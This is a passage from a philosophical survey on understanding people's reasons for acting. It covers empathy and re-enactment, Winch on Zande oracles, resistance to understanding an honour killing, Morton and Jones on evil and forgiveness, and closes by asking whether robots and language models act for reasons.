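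In a lecture abstract in Bucknell Philosophy's *Stephen Grimm, Associate Professor of Philosophy at Fordham University* (2014), Grimm asks whether we need to appeal to values or goods to understand people, as we appeal to causes, mechanisms and laws to understand nature. According to Morales's summary in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, Grimm answers that understanding people involves taking something to be good as well as grasping a structure. By contrast, we can understand why acid turns litmus red without seeing anything good in red litmus.

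Grimm allows that structure matters for people as well. On O'Brien's reading, he thinks that a reader of Tyler Stovall's *Paris Noir* learns what a space of possibilities contains, how those things typically behave, and why some of that behaviour is more common than the rest. A student of the tides learns much the same sort of thing, but the tides have no point of view from which high water is worth bringing about. O'Brien objects that Grimm asks too much in requiring us to see an action as "desirable" or "choiceworthy", because her third observer understands Gore's concession while preferring that he had fought on. Dishaw makes a similar criticism.

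We might use re-enactment to soften Grimm's requirement. When you imagine Frank's decision, a beer briefly looks worth having, and then you go back to disliking beer. Perhaps an interpreter has to find the act choiceworthy only from within the imagined point of view. Interpreters could then try to do what the weaker claim requires, which is to recognise the good the agent saw. But they would have to be able to imagine the agent's point of view without changing it.

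### Goldie's objection

Peter Goldie thought that we can never fully succeed in taking an agent's point of view. As Maibom explains in *Imagining Being Someone Else*, Goldie argued that we would have to represent the agent's background beliefs, moods, attitudes and other features of her personality. There are a great many of these, and they also affect her without her thinking about them, while an interpreter who tries to imagine having them has to think about them.

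Suppose that Frank is shy and hesitates at the door because the café is full. He is thinking about the people inside, who all seem to be looking at him, and not about his shyness. If you are not shy, the crowd does not look like that to you, so you have to add "I am shy" to what you imagine and work out what a shy person would do. You may get the right answer, but you have distorted Frank's deliberation by adding a premise about him that it did not contain.

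The objection has less force when little depends on character. A chess player who asks what she would do in her opponent's place needs only the position on the board, the rules and the wish to win, all of which both players share. The objection has more force for the house sale. When the brother opened her letter, he knew what he had to do, without first reasoning that he was a man who trusted astrologers. The man on the telephone has to add that trust as an assumption, which may be why he can follow the reasoning to the end and still feel that he has been doing a sum.

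Defenders of empathy reply that Goldie sets the wrong standard. He himself argued that it is conceptually impossible to become another person by taking her perspective, and the entry on empathy concludes that we should not measure understanding by how close it comes to this. An interpreter who imagines being Frank always knows that he is not Frank. He approximates Frank's view by adding some attitudes to his own and leaving others out. Other people can criticise the result, and so can Frank, who may say that he didn't mind the crowd but had caught sight of his old employer. Hans-Georg Gadamer went further, holding that we always take our own framework with us. For him, understanding others means combining their outlook with ours, so our own idea of what voting or prayer is may change as well.

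How good the approximation can be depends on what we have to imagine. It is easy to imagine believing that the earth is flat. It is much harder to imagine fear if you have never felt any, and L. A. Paul has argued that people without children cannot know what it would be like for them to be parents. Others think we can build up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones, with help from novels, films and the testimony of people who have had it. The man might start from a time when he had an operation on a surgeon's advice, which he could not check, because he knows from it what it is like to hand over a decision and feel relieved.

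But that may be the wrong experience to start from. He trusted the surgeon because he thought she knew about the disease, whereas his brother does not claim that the astrologer knows anything about house prices. Before the man can choose a suitable experience of his own, he needs to know what sort of thing his brother was doing when he consulted the astrologer. Collingwood's historian needs the same kind of knowledge. However vivid his imagination, he cannot picture the emperor's situation until he knows what an edict was and what an emperor could do with one.

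### Finding our feet

Wittgenstein remarked that one person can be a complete enigma to another, and that we learn this when we come to a country with entirely strange traditions. We may have mastered the language and still not understand the people, though he says this is not because we don't know what they are saying to themselves. The usual English version ends, "We cannot find our feet with them". Thompson's *The Significance of Interculturality for the Problem of (In)Transparency* gives the last line as "We cannot find ourselves in them".

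On the first translation, someone who cannot find himself in other people seems to have trouble with re-enactment, while on the second, someone who cannot find his feet with them does not know how to go on in their company, for example when to laugh or whether an invitation is serious. Wittgenstein's aside favours the second reading, because he thinks we might still be lost even if we could overhear everything the strangers said to themselves and so had all their premises.

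Peter Winch, who saw acting for a reason as a kind of rule-following, built an account of social science on ideas like these. He thought that the people acting must themselves have some grasp of the rules. *philosophy of science for psychiatry* (2009), a blog post on his work, uses the example of voting. A woman makes a cross on a piece of paper, folds it and drops it into a box. To understand her, we have to know what makes this a correct way of voting. We might discover that most people in her town vote after work, or that the rich vote more often than the poor, but we could not learn from such statistics that she was voting. Charles Taylor concluded more modestly that we have to describe an activity in the participants' terms before we try to explain it. Some anthropologists believe they can learn those terms only by joining in. The ethnographer James Spradley recommended listening to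 people for hours on end and letting their culture take over one's mental life.

Winch's best-known example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. When a Zande has an important decision to make, or suspects that someone is bewitching him, he may consult the poison oracle. He gives a fowl poison, asks his question, and takes the answer from whether the bird lives or dies. When a second bird contradicts the first, the Azande say that the poison was bad or that someone broke a taboo, and they show little interest in whether oracles work.

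Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch* describes the problem Winch set himself in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964): how to make institutions like Azande witchcraft intelligible in our terms when their standards of rationality seem so unlike ours. Winch admired Evans-Pritchard but thought he had gone wrong, and noted with some disapproval that he keeps remarking that there are obviously no witches. The blog post *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) argues that Winch objected to the claim that the scientific picture agrees with reality and the magical one does not, and not simply to Evans-Pritchard's disagreement with the Azande. In Winch's view, that claim treats each picture as something one could compare with reality without using any particular way of finding out what is real. He thought that someone who presses the Azande about their contradictory oracles misunderstands what the Azande are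 doing, because that person treats the oracle as a scientific hypothesis that the Azande are too lazy to test.

Winch makes a similar point about the rites that the Azande perform for their crops. They know how to plant and weed, and they do both. He suggests that the rites help them come to terms with the fact that a crop may fail whatever they do. He compares this with Christian prayer. A farmer who prays for rain and adds "if it be Thy will" is not using prayer as a technique for producing rain, so a neighbour who offered him rainfall figures to show that it doesn't work would have misunderstood what he was doing.

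### The charge of relativism

If each practice has its own standards, it can seem that no outsider may call it mistaken. *understanding a primitive society*, an article in *Philosophy* with the same title as Winch's essay, describes how some followers of Wittgenstein treated religion as a "language game" with its own standards of reason, and so as immune to outside criticism. Some readers saw this as a subtle way for believers to evade criticism. The article suggests that Wittgenstein might not have approved, and examines Winch's essay as a similar case.

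Winch anticipated this charge. He says that we must be able to check people's beliefs against something independent of them, and that giving this up would lead straight to an extreme relativism. He denies only that scientific experiment is the sole way to check them. A Zande can make mistakes by Zande standards, for example by using poison that has gone bad. Winch also thinks that we can begin to understand a culture unlike our own by asking what birth, sexual relations and death mean to its people, since these are part of life in every society.

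This answers the crude version of the charge, on which whatever a community believes is true for it. It is less help to someone whom the oracle has named as the witch who killed his neighbour's child. He wants to know whether there are any witches, and it won't help him to hear that the oracle was consulted correctly or that the practice expresses an attitude to misfortune. Winch may be right that we misdescribe the practice if we start by treating it as bad science. But we can accept that, as Taylor does, and still criticise the practice once we have described it properly.

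Critical Theorists, who come out of the Marxist tradition, have a different worry: that the participants' view is often not the most important one, because it can hide people's unacknowledged motives and the power that others have over them. We might understand perfectly what consulting the oracle means to the Azande and still not know who benefits from its verdicts. Jürgen Habermas's solution was to move back and forth between the participants' perspective and that of someone studying the structure of their society. This is reasonable advice, but a student of the practice who follows it still needs the participants' view, along with knowledge of the society's structure.

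Most people acquire that view without study. *Human agency, reasons, and inter-subjective understanding*, which objected to Davidson's causal picture, traces our grasp of what others are doing to know-how in roughly Gilbert Ryle's sense, an ability like riding a bicycle, which we exercise partly in perceiving. Otherwise, the paper argues, we would face an infinite regress. To infer that the woman wants to avoid the dog, you must already see her as going round something, and not just as moving her legs. If seeing that required a further inference, that inference would need its own starting point, and so on. Some understanding must therefore not come from inference. Someone who has lived with dogs and pavements has that understanding of the woman, whereas someone who has never seen a card game may watch four people play bridge all evening and see only hands putting down cards.

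### The astrologer's client again

The man on the telephone now tries to re-enact the sale. He imagines having his brother's aim and principle and receiving the astrologer's advice, and he decides to sell, as his brother did. He has completed all three steps of a simulation.

But the man does not know what consulting an astrologer means to his brother. His brother may treat her advice like a weather forecast, in which case he would care whether she had been right before. He may have needed her to settle a decision he could not settle himself, in which case another astrologer, or perhaps a coin, would have done as well. Or he may obey her as some people obey a priest, so that asking for a second opinion would be a kind of betrayal. The inference from her advice to the sale is the same in all three cases, but the man still cannot say whether his brother would have taken a different astrologer's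 advice, as someone who understood the sale could.

Suppose that the astrologer has a daughter who grew up in the waiting room. She knows what clients ask, when they come back, and why they hardly ever complain if a prediction fails. She can tell from the way the brother wrote to her mother that he wanted someone to obey and would have been offended by an offer of a second reading. But she has never been able to make a decision like that herself. When she imagines receiving the letter, it seems to have no bearing on her own house. She knows the practice much better than the man does, but she cannot re-enact the inference.

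Evans-Pritchard is a less clear case. He kept a supply of oracle poison, ran his household in the field by the oracle's answers, and reported that he found this as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew. So he could base a decision about his own day on the death of a fowl, though he believed there were no witches. Taking part in a practice may enable someone to reason as its members do without sharing their beliefs, but the example of the astrologer's daughter shows that it need not.

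Winch distinguished astrology from Zande magic. In the same essay he suggests that astrology in a modern society may depend on astronomy and technology somewhat as a Black Mass depends on the Mass. To understand a Black Mass, one has to know the rite it perverts and that the church condemns it. If astrology is like this, the man already belongs to the culture that his brother's practice comes from, and he knows its low reputation there. Winch thinks that in such a case we can call a practice irrational by standards its practitioners cannot reject. The man still needs to know how this client relates to this astrologer, but he could learn most of that in a long conversation.

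Following Sandis's distinction between the things people ask about an act, one might say that he and the daughter have answers to different questions. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Sandis (2012) goes further in *The Things We Do and Why We Do Them*, arguing that an action has many explanations, which serve different purposes, and that none of them is the real one. The review describes his treatment of an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose between four identical pairs of tights. People strongly preferred the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when giving their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have made a difference. Sandis does not conclude that their stated reasons were false, because the position helps explain why they came to see one pair more favourably, and the features they saw in it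 still guided their choice.

If Sandis is right, we need not decide whether the man or the daughter has the true explanation of the sale, because he can show how someone might get from the advice to selling while she explains what the brother was doing in taking the advice. But the reviewer would have liked to hear more about how the different explanations constrain one another, and they clearly do in this case. The man cannot know which reasoning to re-enact until he knows whether his brother was consulting an expert or obeying a priest. He has been imagining a client who wanted a forecast, so he will have to start again when the daughter tells him which it was.

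She would still predict the brother's next action better than he does. If that is enough for understanding, she understands the sale well, and her failure to re-enact it matters little. Yet she may say, as the man does, that she doesn't know how anyone could do such a thing. To her, the step from the letter to the sale merely seems silly, but a listener who tries to follow the father's reasoning to his daughter's death may be able to take every step and refuse to.

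## Agents with wrong-headed or revolting principles

The man on the telephone and the listener both reject the agent's principle. The man only thinks his brother's principle is false, and he would gladly reason from the astrologer's advice to the sale of a house if he could. The listener who follows the father's reasoning also finds the father's principle abhorrent, and does not want to reach his conclusion.

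An abhorrent principle can be easy to follow. Jurors who hear that a man poisoned his aunt for her money follow his reasoning without effort, though they detest the idea that one may kill for an inheritance. The principle of obeying astrologers hurts hardly anyone, yet it can baffle a listener. Abhorrence might still make some acts harder to understand. Or perhaps a listener who recoils has understood as much as anyone could and is only refusing to consider the act further.

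We can vary how bad the act is while keeping the reasoning much the same. Suppose a second father believes that honour requires him never to speak to his daughter again, because she has married a man he did not choose. Most listeners would think him cruel, but they could imagine his shame, the neighbours' talk and his decision to shut the door on her. If they cannot do this for the father who kills, the difficulty has to do with the killing, not the idea of honour. This doesn't yet show that moral revulsion stops them, because the father who kills also gives up far more than the second father.

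### The father's code

A real case helps fill in what "honour requires it" leaves out. *Empathy, honour, and the apprenticeship of violence* (Bullot, 2019) discusses the murder of Fadime Sahindal, who moved to Sweden with her Kurdish family when she was seven. As a university student she fell in love with a Swedish man. When her family found out in 1998, her father and brother attacked and threatened her. She went to the police and the press, a court convicted her brother, and she told her story to the Swedish parliament. In January 2002 she secretly visited her sister's flat. Her father heard of it and shot her dead in front of her mother and sisters.

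Bullot follows the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in treating honour as a right to respect. An honour code is a set of shared norms about how people gain or lose this right and what they must do when it changes. Under some patriarchal codes, a father must guard his daughter's chastity until she marries, or he and his family lose their right to respect. According to In-Mind's *Family Honour and the Purity of the Family's Essence*, families in honour cultures keep their rank by protecting the purity of an essence that all relatives share. One daughter's conduct can therefore lower the standing of everyone related to her.

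A listener who knows this can answer new questions, such as why a son's love affair would probably not have called for the same response and why other relatives thought the matter was their business too. Bullot reports that a group of the father's friends and relatives endorsed the killing. In other cases, a family council has decided on the punishment and who should carry it out.

The listener may still suspect that only a sick man could act on such a code. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen explains violence by a lasting or temporary loss of empathy. Bullot thinks this explanation fits honour killings badly. Relatives who stalk someone for weeks or months are not having a brief lapse, and they are unlikely to all have the same kind of personality. They also tend to follow their victim's thoughts closely, since her decision to defy the code enrages them. Sahindal's father claimed to be mentally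 ill, but the psychiatrist who examined him for his trial disagreed. The psychiatric report did say he lacked the ability to empathise, and Bullot found no direct studies of empathy in people who commit honour killings, so Baron-Cohen may be partly right. Even so, the father seems to have acted on a principle, with reasoning that a listener can follow.

### Failed understanding as failed empathy

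Sodoma (2024), in *Why severe moral transgressions are often difficult to understand*, asks why people so often say they cannot understand terrible wrongs. Trivial wrongs do not usually puzzle us in this way, and we understand many things we disagree with. She answers that with terrible wrongs, we try to *empathize* with the agent as they were when they acted, and fail. By empathy she means simulation, or re-enacting the agent's reasoning. She accepts that we have other ways of working out what people think, but holds that we use simulation when understanding someone is both important and difficult.

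Sodoma thinks we fail for two reasons, because there are two broad kinds of seriously wrong act. On a *privative* conception of evil, to act badly is to fail at acting well. This fits the "wanton", who cannot control his impulses or carry out a plan. On a *perversive* conception, a wrongdoer may act just as fully as a good person does, but in the service of a different order. This fits the "evil schemer", who thinks clearly, controls himself and does horrible things on purpose. Sodoma groups two other characters with the schemer: the fanatic, whose ideology makes his wrongs look admirable or even required, and the egoist, who doesn't care about morality. Unlike the wanton, all three act on what they take to be their best reasons.

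Neither conception covers every case. Christine Korsgaard holds that acting commits a person to the moral law, which implies that wrongdoers never fully exercise their agency, yet some of them seem to. But a theory designed for schemers leaves out people who do terrible things on a whim or without thinking. Sodoma adds that many real acts probably have something of both.

The wanton has no coherent deliberation for us to re-enact. An interpreter could invent some reasoning that ends in the act, but he would be projecting it onto an agent who never reasoned that way. The wanton may say afterwards that he doesn't know why he did it, as Dave does about kneeling in the road. We can sometimes understand him a little better by imagining an emotion that influenced him. But if the act is not fully intelligible even to him, empathy will give us at most a partial understanding of it.

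The father is like the fanatics in that he had a line of reasoning and the listener knows what it was. Sodoma thinks we often fail to re-enact such reasoning because of *empathic resistance*, which means that our own moral commitments limit what we are able or willing to imagine.

### Resistance in fiction

She takes this idea from the philosophy of literature. Readers go along with almost any fact an author invents, including time travel and a man who turns into a beetle, but they balk when the author wants them to imagine that something deeply wrong is right. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*. Hume noticed it in 1757. *Empathy for the devil* (Morton 2011) quotes his remark that entering into the opinions of another age is easy, but that changing our moral sentiments takes "a very violent effort".

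Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable or unwilling to take on certain perspectives, even in fiction. Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that they are unwilling. Kendall Walton and Brian Weatherson think that readers are unable to. On their view, whether an act is wrong depends on more basic facts about it, such as who suffered and what the killer wanted. An author who has described a cruel murder cannot just add that it was kind, much as he cannot describe a five-sided figure and add that it is square.

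Gendler replied in 2006 that readers do not have to imagine everything in detail. They can carry on with a story that is not fully coherent by attending to the parts that are. So even if she grants that they cannot imagine the murder being kind, she still needs to explain why this stops them when other incoherence does not. She thinks it stops them because they do not want to pick up a way of looking at the actual world.

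One of Morton's invented cases shows why someone might worry about this. A man with a violent temper is attacking a slow co-worker when his wife arrives with their lunch. She is taken aback, but she is well practised at following her husband's point of view. Soon she sees the co-worker as her husband does and understands the assault. She then finds that she has a motive to join in, so she grabs the co-worker by the tie and holds him while her husband hits him.

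Morton also points out that readers do identify with Macbeth and Raskolnikov. This is compatible with Hume's point, because we can imagine Macbeth's ambition without imagining that murdering a king is right. The examples suggest that a murderer who thinks he is doing wrong may be easier to re-enact than one who thinks he is doing his duty. Most people can imagine wanting a crown, as Macbeth does, but to re-enact the father's reasoning they have to imagine owing their family a daughter's death.

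### Where the listener gets stuck

Sodoma thinks resistance can arise at two points in a simulation. The first is when the listener tries to match the father's state of mind. Taking on someone's belief in imagination just means imagining that it is true. If the listener cannot imagine that a father has a duty to kill his daughter, he cannot take on the father's belief that he has one, and the simulation never starts. Gregory Currie thinks our own attitudes also limit which desires we are willing to take on in imagination.

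The second point comes later, when the listener reasons from what he has imagined. He has to keep his own conflicting attitudes out of the reasoning, which philosophers call *quarantining* them. Stueber, who defended re-enactment against Hempel, thinks this is hard with moral commitments, because people who hold them become "emotionally attuned" to them. Suppose the listener has imagined the shame, the waiting relatives and the duty. He then pictures the daughter, is horrified, and finds himself deciding to let her live, which isn't what the father decided.

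Our attempts to understand wrongdoers may fail at different points, depending on the wrongdoer. Sodoma suggests that we may be unable to match a fanatic's moral beliefs or a sadist's desires, or to weigh things up with an egoist's indifference to morality.

If horror interrupts the listener's attempt to understand even when he doesn't want it to, abhorrence adds a real obstacle. One could test this with an actor who has to play the father, since he has every reason to succeed. If he is willing but still can't make the decision seem like one a person could reach, something other than unwillingness is stopping him. If he succeeds after a month of rehearsals, perhaps most listeners just haven't tried. Probably some listeners can't understand the decision and others haven't tried, though both will say "I can't understand it".

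In either case the listener fails only at re-enactment. He can still know what the father believed, which code the belief came from, and what else that code would require of him. Sodoma agrees that more theoretical ways of understanding remain open. So her argument relies heavily on its first step, the claim that people who say they cannot understand an atrocity mean that they cannot empathize with whoever committed it. This is plausible for a listener who asks "How *could* he?", but less plausible for one who stops asking once he hears about the honour code.

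### Should we try harder?

Sodoma thinks we could do nothing to understand the wanton but could in principle succeed with the father. We could give up our own moral commitments, though this would be a bad idea if they are correct. We could also become more willing to entertain a perspective like his, or practise keeping our own attitudes out of it.

Olivia Bailey has argued that people have a basic need for empathy, so even the virtuous have some reason to empathize with the mildly vicious. Sodoma thinks this reason is weaker when the wrong is severe, and she gives more weight to the victims. Morton has observed that victims usually find what happened to them incomprehensible, so to empathize with them we may need to be able to see it that way too. Empathizing with the father may also involve looking at his daughter in a way we would rather not be able to.

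Other reasons have to do with ourselves. Morton and Grimm think that understanding wrongdoers lets us see how similar we are to them, and Anja Berninger thinks that empathizing with fictional wrongdoers can make us usefully less sure of our own characters. But Berninger also cites evidence that people are more likely to forgive a wrong if they think they could have done something like it, and she doubts that forgiveness is always appropriate. Therapists and detectives may need to understand wrongdoers to prevent further harm. They may not need empathy for this, and if they do, Sodoma suggests that they could be specially trained to empathize on everyone else's behalf. She concludes that we have some reason to avoid empathizing in these cases, mainly out of regard for the victims, and that the reasons for empathizing are inconclusive.

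The point about victims fits Fadime Sahindal less well. She knew that people who lived by a code like her family's might think she deserved to die, and she kept away from home because she feared another attack. She spoke in parliament because she hoped Swedes would better understand violence against immigrant women. A listener who studies the code her father acted on is doing something close to what she asked of her audience, though perhaps she could not have re-enacted his decision either.

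### Is evil incomprehensible?

Some writers think the difficulty comes from evil itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil*, the historian Inga Clendinnen thinks that to call an act evil is just to say that it defies explanation. She and others would drop the concept, since it cannot explain why anyone does anything. The first puzzle in *Three Puzzles about Evil* is how anyone could have a satisfactory theory of evil if it were fundamentally incomprehensible.

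In a chapter of *Being Evil* on the horror and incomprehensibility of evil, Luke Russell says, as Sodoma reports, that the most plausible sense in which evil acts are incomprehensible is that we cannot imagine choosing them. You may be able to imagine shoplifting, he says, but he hopes you cannot imagine walking into a church in Sri Lanka on Easter Sunday to blow up the worshippers. Sodoma points out that this differs slightly from a failure of empathy. Russell wants you to imagine yourself in the bomber's situation and see whether you could choose as he did, whereas in empathy you try to recreate the bomber's own perspective.

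This sense of "incomprehensible" seems too weak to support the idea that evil cannot be understood. Many people cannot imagine choosing to climb a cliff without a rope, but they can understand a climber who explains why she does it. Whether an act is incomprehensible in this sense also depends on who is trying to imagine choosing it. 4Columns' *Being Evil* quotes Russell's remark that good and wise people cannot imagine themselves choosing evil acts, and asks who these people are. The relatives who endorsed the Sahindal killing could presumably imagine choosing it, but that did not make it less evil.

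### Morton's analogies

Morton is more optimistic about understanding evil, and starts with a woman on a high diving board. She is frightened, hesitates, and then runs and dives. Her desires and beliefs explain why she dived, but not how she was able to, since she also had strong motives for climbing back down. Morton thinks empathy mostly helps with this second question. To act as they do, people often have to get past a barrier of fear, disgust, sympathy or decency. According to the publisher's description of Morton's *On Evil*, he thinks evil occurs when inner barriers of this kind break down.

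Morton says that we often know well enough why someone took part in a genocide but are still deeply puzzled about how he could. He thinks this is partly due to our own decency, because people who have learned not to treat certain acts as options for themselves also find it hard to imagine anyone else choosing them. To get around this, he proposes that we look for an ordinary occasion when we got past a barrier of our own in a similar way.

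Someone trying to understand another person's action can easily compare it to the wrong occasion in their own life. Morton imagines a prison visitor who wants to understand a man with a violent temper. The visitor remembers being late for a flight, noticing that his slow taxi driver came from Somalia, and making a racist remark about punctuality. He thinks both he and the violent man seized on an irrelevant detail about someone to let out their irritation. Morton suspects that this is only *pseudo-empathy*, fellow feeling that brings no understanding. The visitor lapsed once and regretted it, whereas the violent man does this sort of thing all the time and doesn't regret being that kind of person.

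A better analogy need not involve wrongdoing. In another of Morton's examples, a woman is too disgusted to pick up after her dog. One day she wipes what she takes to be chocolate cake off her partner's dress, then realises that it wasn't cake, because her slice is intact. From then on she imagines cake whenever the dog relieves itself, and finds the task easy. Morton compares her with a former smoker who relapses while comforting a friend, and with a shy man who uses the excitement of running after a woman with her library book to ask her out for coffee. These people overcome different barriers by different means, and only some of them are glad they did, so at most one of them is a good analogy for a particular atrocity.

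The father's barrier was presumably his love for his daughter. Perhaps he got past it as the dog owner did, by coming to see her as something else, such as a stain on the family. A listener could grasp this explanation without imagining that killing her was right. But the explanation might be false, and Morton stresses that whether an analogy gives real understanding depends on the psychological facts of the case.

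Sodoma objects that the method relies on reasoning by analogy, not empathy. This need not trouble a listener who only wants to understand and doesn't mind how. She also thinks the method is likely to fail where we need it most, because we don't regard severe wrongs as similar enough to everyday lapses. Morton can answer this objection because he thinks we play down the similarities to keep our distance from people we despise, so our failure to see a resemblance is weak evidence that there is none.

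Another problem is that Morton's account works best for people who had to overcome their own decency, and the father may have thought that killing was the decent thing to do. The example of the dog owner might help us see how he got past his love for his daughter, but not how he came to think that he ought to.

### To understand all is to forgive all

A listener may also resist calling the killing understandable because he doesn't want to excuse it. If "to understand all is to forgive all," as the proverb has it, he has reason to worry. Ward Jones, in *Explanation and Condemnation*, traces the exact French wording to *War and Peace*. Madame de Staël had written earlier, and more cautiously, that understanding everything makes one very charitable. Jones treats the proverb as an exaggerated way of saying that people feel some psychological tension between understanding a wrong and condemning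 the person who did it.

The novelist Bernhard Schlink thinks the tension comes from reasons explanations themselves, which show that an act was in some way appropriate from the agent's point of view. Others think it comes from identifying with the wrongdoer. Jones argues that malice is a counterexample to both ideas. Suppose someone hurt a neighbour because he wanted to see the neighbour suffer. We know his reason, and we can even imagine having his desire and deciding as he did. None of this makes us condemn him any less, and we need not think we would have done the same, since we do not share his desire.

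So if the proverb contains some truth, Jones thinks, it must be about *better* understanding. He finds two accounts of this. Raimond Gaita, following Socrates, thinks that nobody could fully understand how precious each human being is and still intend to harm one. Sadists seem to have a refined sense of human dignity, because they enjoy violating it, but Gaita thinks this only resembles a real understanding of dignity. On this view malice is a kind of ignorance. Jones observes that we tend to be less angry about harm done in ignorance, even if the person ought to have known better. If a friend throws away a woman's poem, she will resent it less if he mistook it for scrap paper than if he meant to hurt her. Gaita does not think that a court should accept the deeper ignorance involved in malice as an excuse.

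Martha Nussbaum, following Seneca, thinks that people who do wrong are partly yielding to pressures from their circumstances. Jones doubts that merely knowing about these pressures makes us more lenient. Unless the pressures left the wrongdoer no choice, we may ask why he did not resist them, and Michael Stocker notes that jurors who have overcome the same difficulties sometimes judge more harshly. But learning about someone's life can also make us pity him. If we learn that a violent man was beaten as a child, we may pity and condemn him at the same time, and the pity weakens the condemnation. Jones defends neither Gaita's account nor Nussbaum's, and says it would take empirical work to show that either kind of understanding has this effect.

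Gaita's account fits Fadime Sahindal's father quite well. He may have been right about everything his daughter had done and still have failed to grasp what her life was worth. Nussbaum would point to the relatives who expected him to act. But Fadime grew up in the same family and rejected its code, and a juror who considered that might judge him more severely.

Some experimental evidence comes from three exploratory studies in Miller, Gordon and Buddie's *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (1999). Participants who had to explain a harmful act were afterwards more condoning towards the perpetrator than participants who formed an impression of him without first explaining what he had done. In another comparison, participants read a researcher's explanation of someone's harmful behaviour. The researcher seemed more condoning to those who read an explanation in terms of the social situation than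 to those who read one in terms of the perpetrator's character.

The first result supports the proverb, although it does not show that the participants understood the act any better after explaining it. The second suggests that someone who explains the father's code in public risks appearing to others to condone the killing, whatever he thinks of it.

Andreychik (2009), in *Ingroup Identity Moderates the Impact of Social Explanations on Intergroup Attitudes*, found that explanations citing circumstances do not necessarily make people respond more positively to members of other groups. This work is about attitudes to groups, not individual wrongdoers, but it counts against any simple rule that to explain is to excuse. The listener can reasonably watch himself for signs of leniency, but he does not need to avoid learning the agent's principles.

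### Verdicts on the honour killing

Suppose the listener now knows the father's reason and the code behind it, but still cannot re-enact the decision. On Davidson's account, the listener understands the killing, because he knows what the father saw in it and that the father acted because of that. Hieronymi adds only that the father took the demands of honour to settle the question of whether to kill. Sliwa would say the listener understands the killing better than before he learned about the code, because he now knows more about why it happened.

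Dray would also say that he understands the killing in a sense, because it matches the father's beliefs, aims and principles. But the father is at the bottom of Dray's scale, where Dray hesitates to speak of understanding. Hempel would ask for evidence that the father was disposed to act on the code. There was some evidence in the Sahindal case, since the father had already attacked his daughter over the code.

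Other views imply that the listener understands the killing in only one respect. On one view, to understand it he must recognise some good that the father saw in it. If the father wanted his neighbours' respect, the listener can recognise that as a good and see how the killing might win it back among people who live by the code. If the father thought that honour demanded her death whatever the neighbours said, the listener recognises honour as a good but doesn't see how the killing serves it. On Winch's view, the listener is beginning to understand what counts as losing and restoring honour, but someone who had lived with the code would understand this much better. Morton would say that the listener knows why the father did it but still has to find out how he could do it.

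For Collingwood, the listener has an explanation but does not yet understand, because he has not gone through the reasoning as if the problem were his own. Sodoma would say the same about the kind of understanding people usually seek after an atrocity. On O'Brien's view, which is the strictest, if killing the daughter was neither justified nor permissible, nobody who sees this can understand it in her sense, and neither can the father, because he is wrong about his reasons. Grimm would reach much the same verdict, unless it is enough for the killing to look choiceworthy from an imagined point of view that the listener cannot reach.

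### Disagreements about the word and about the father

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides differ mostly in how they use the word "understand". Without using that word, a follower of Davidson and a follower of O'Brien can agree that the father killed his daughter because he thought honour required it, and that this did not justify the killing. They can also agree that the listener knows both things but has no idea how anyone could think the killing justified.

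But O'Brien also claims that people who ask for an agent's reasons normally want to see that the act was justified or at least permissible. If most listeners stop asking once they have heard about the honour code, that is evidence against O'Brien's claim. Sodoma's claim that people who ask are trying to empathize can be tested in a similar way.

The dispute about re-enactment is also substantive. Stueber thinks that we need re-enactment to see which of the father's thoughts were relevant to his decision. Defenders of the theory-theory, who think we understand others by applying a theory of human behaviour, would expect a good enough theory of honour cultures to work just as well. The two sides should therefore disagree about how well a listener who cannot re-enact the decision could judge what the father would have done if his daughter had left her boyfriend and asked to come home. Morton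 uses a similar test for pseudo-empathy: whether we become better at anticipating what the other person will do, think and feel.

If Gaita's claim about ignorance is right, the father had never properly grasped something about his daughter, and in that sense he did not fully understand what he was doing. Someone might in principle have brought him to see it before he went to the flat. If Gaita is wrong, the father may have known exactly what she was worth and put honour first.

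## Whether artificial agents act for reasons

The father, the brother and the woman who crossed the road all acted for reasons, but it is unclear whether a machine does. People say that a cleaning robot turned round because there were stairs ahead, much as they say that the woman crossed because there was a dog. The explanation of her crossing is literally true because she acted in light of the dog's presence. If the robot does not act in light of anything, the stairs explain its turn only in the way that acid explains why litmus paper turns red.

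In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (2021), Sandis grants that there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Its programming provides what he calls the structuring cause, and its surroundings provide the triggering cause. For the cleaning robot, these might be a rule that reverses the wheels when a sensor detects a drop, and the drop itself. But a reason why someone acts need not be a reason for which they act. The man missed his lecture because he overslept, but oversleeping was not a reason for which he acted. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, however, he does act for that reason. Sandis asks whether a robot can ever act in this way, on a consideration that it takes to favour what it is doing. He thinks the question matters because, if machines are going to make important decisions for us, they should make them for reasons.

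The way people talk about machines does not settle whether machines act for reasons. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *The AI of the Beholder*, Sandis and Harper (2021) agree that people now talk this way about even the most basic machines, but say this is only because people use the word "thinking" more loosely. Similarly, someone who says that a robot turned round because of the stairs may mean only that the stairs triggered the turn.

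### Reasons as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett thought that we may properly ascribe reasons to a machine if doing so predicts its behaviour well. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy that people use all the time. We assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. For example, we expect a chess computer to protect its queen, although we know nothing about its circuits. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of behaviour, really does have beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides could show otherwise.

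Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this strategy works on large language models. In one experiment, they described a patient to a model and gave it sixteen questions about whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Three were about how likely the disease was, and thirteen required a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of these decisions were equivalent but worded differently. For example, a model might have to recommend a test if the probability of disease was above 10%, or decide whether to test given that missing a case was nine times as bad as testing a healthy person. It might also have to accept or refuse a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is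 above 10%.

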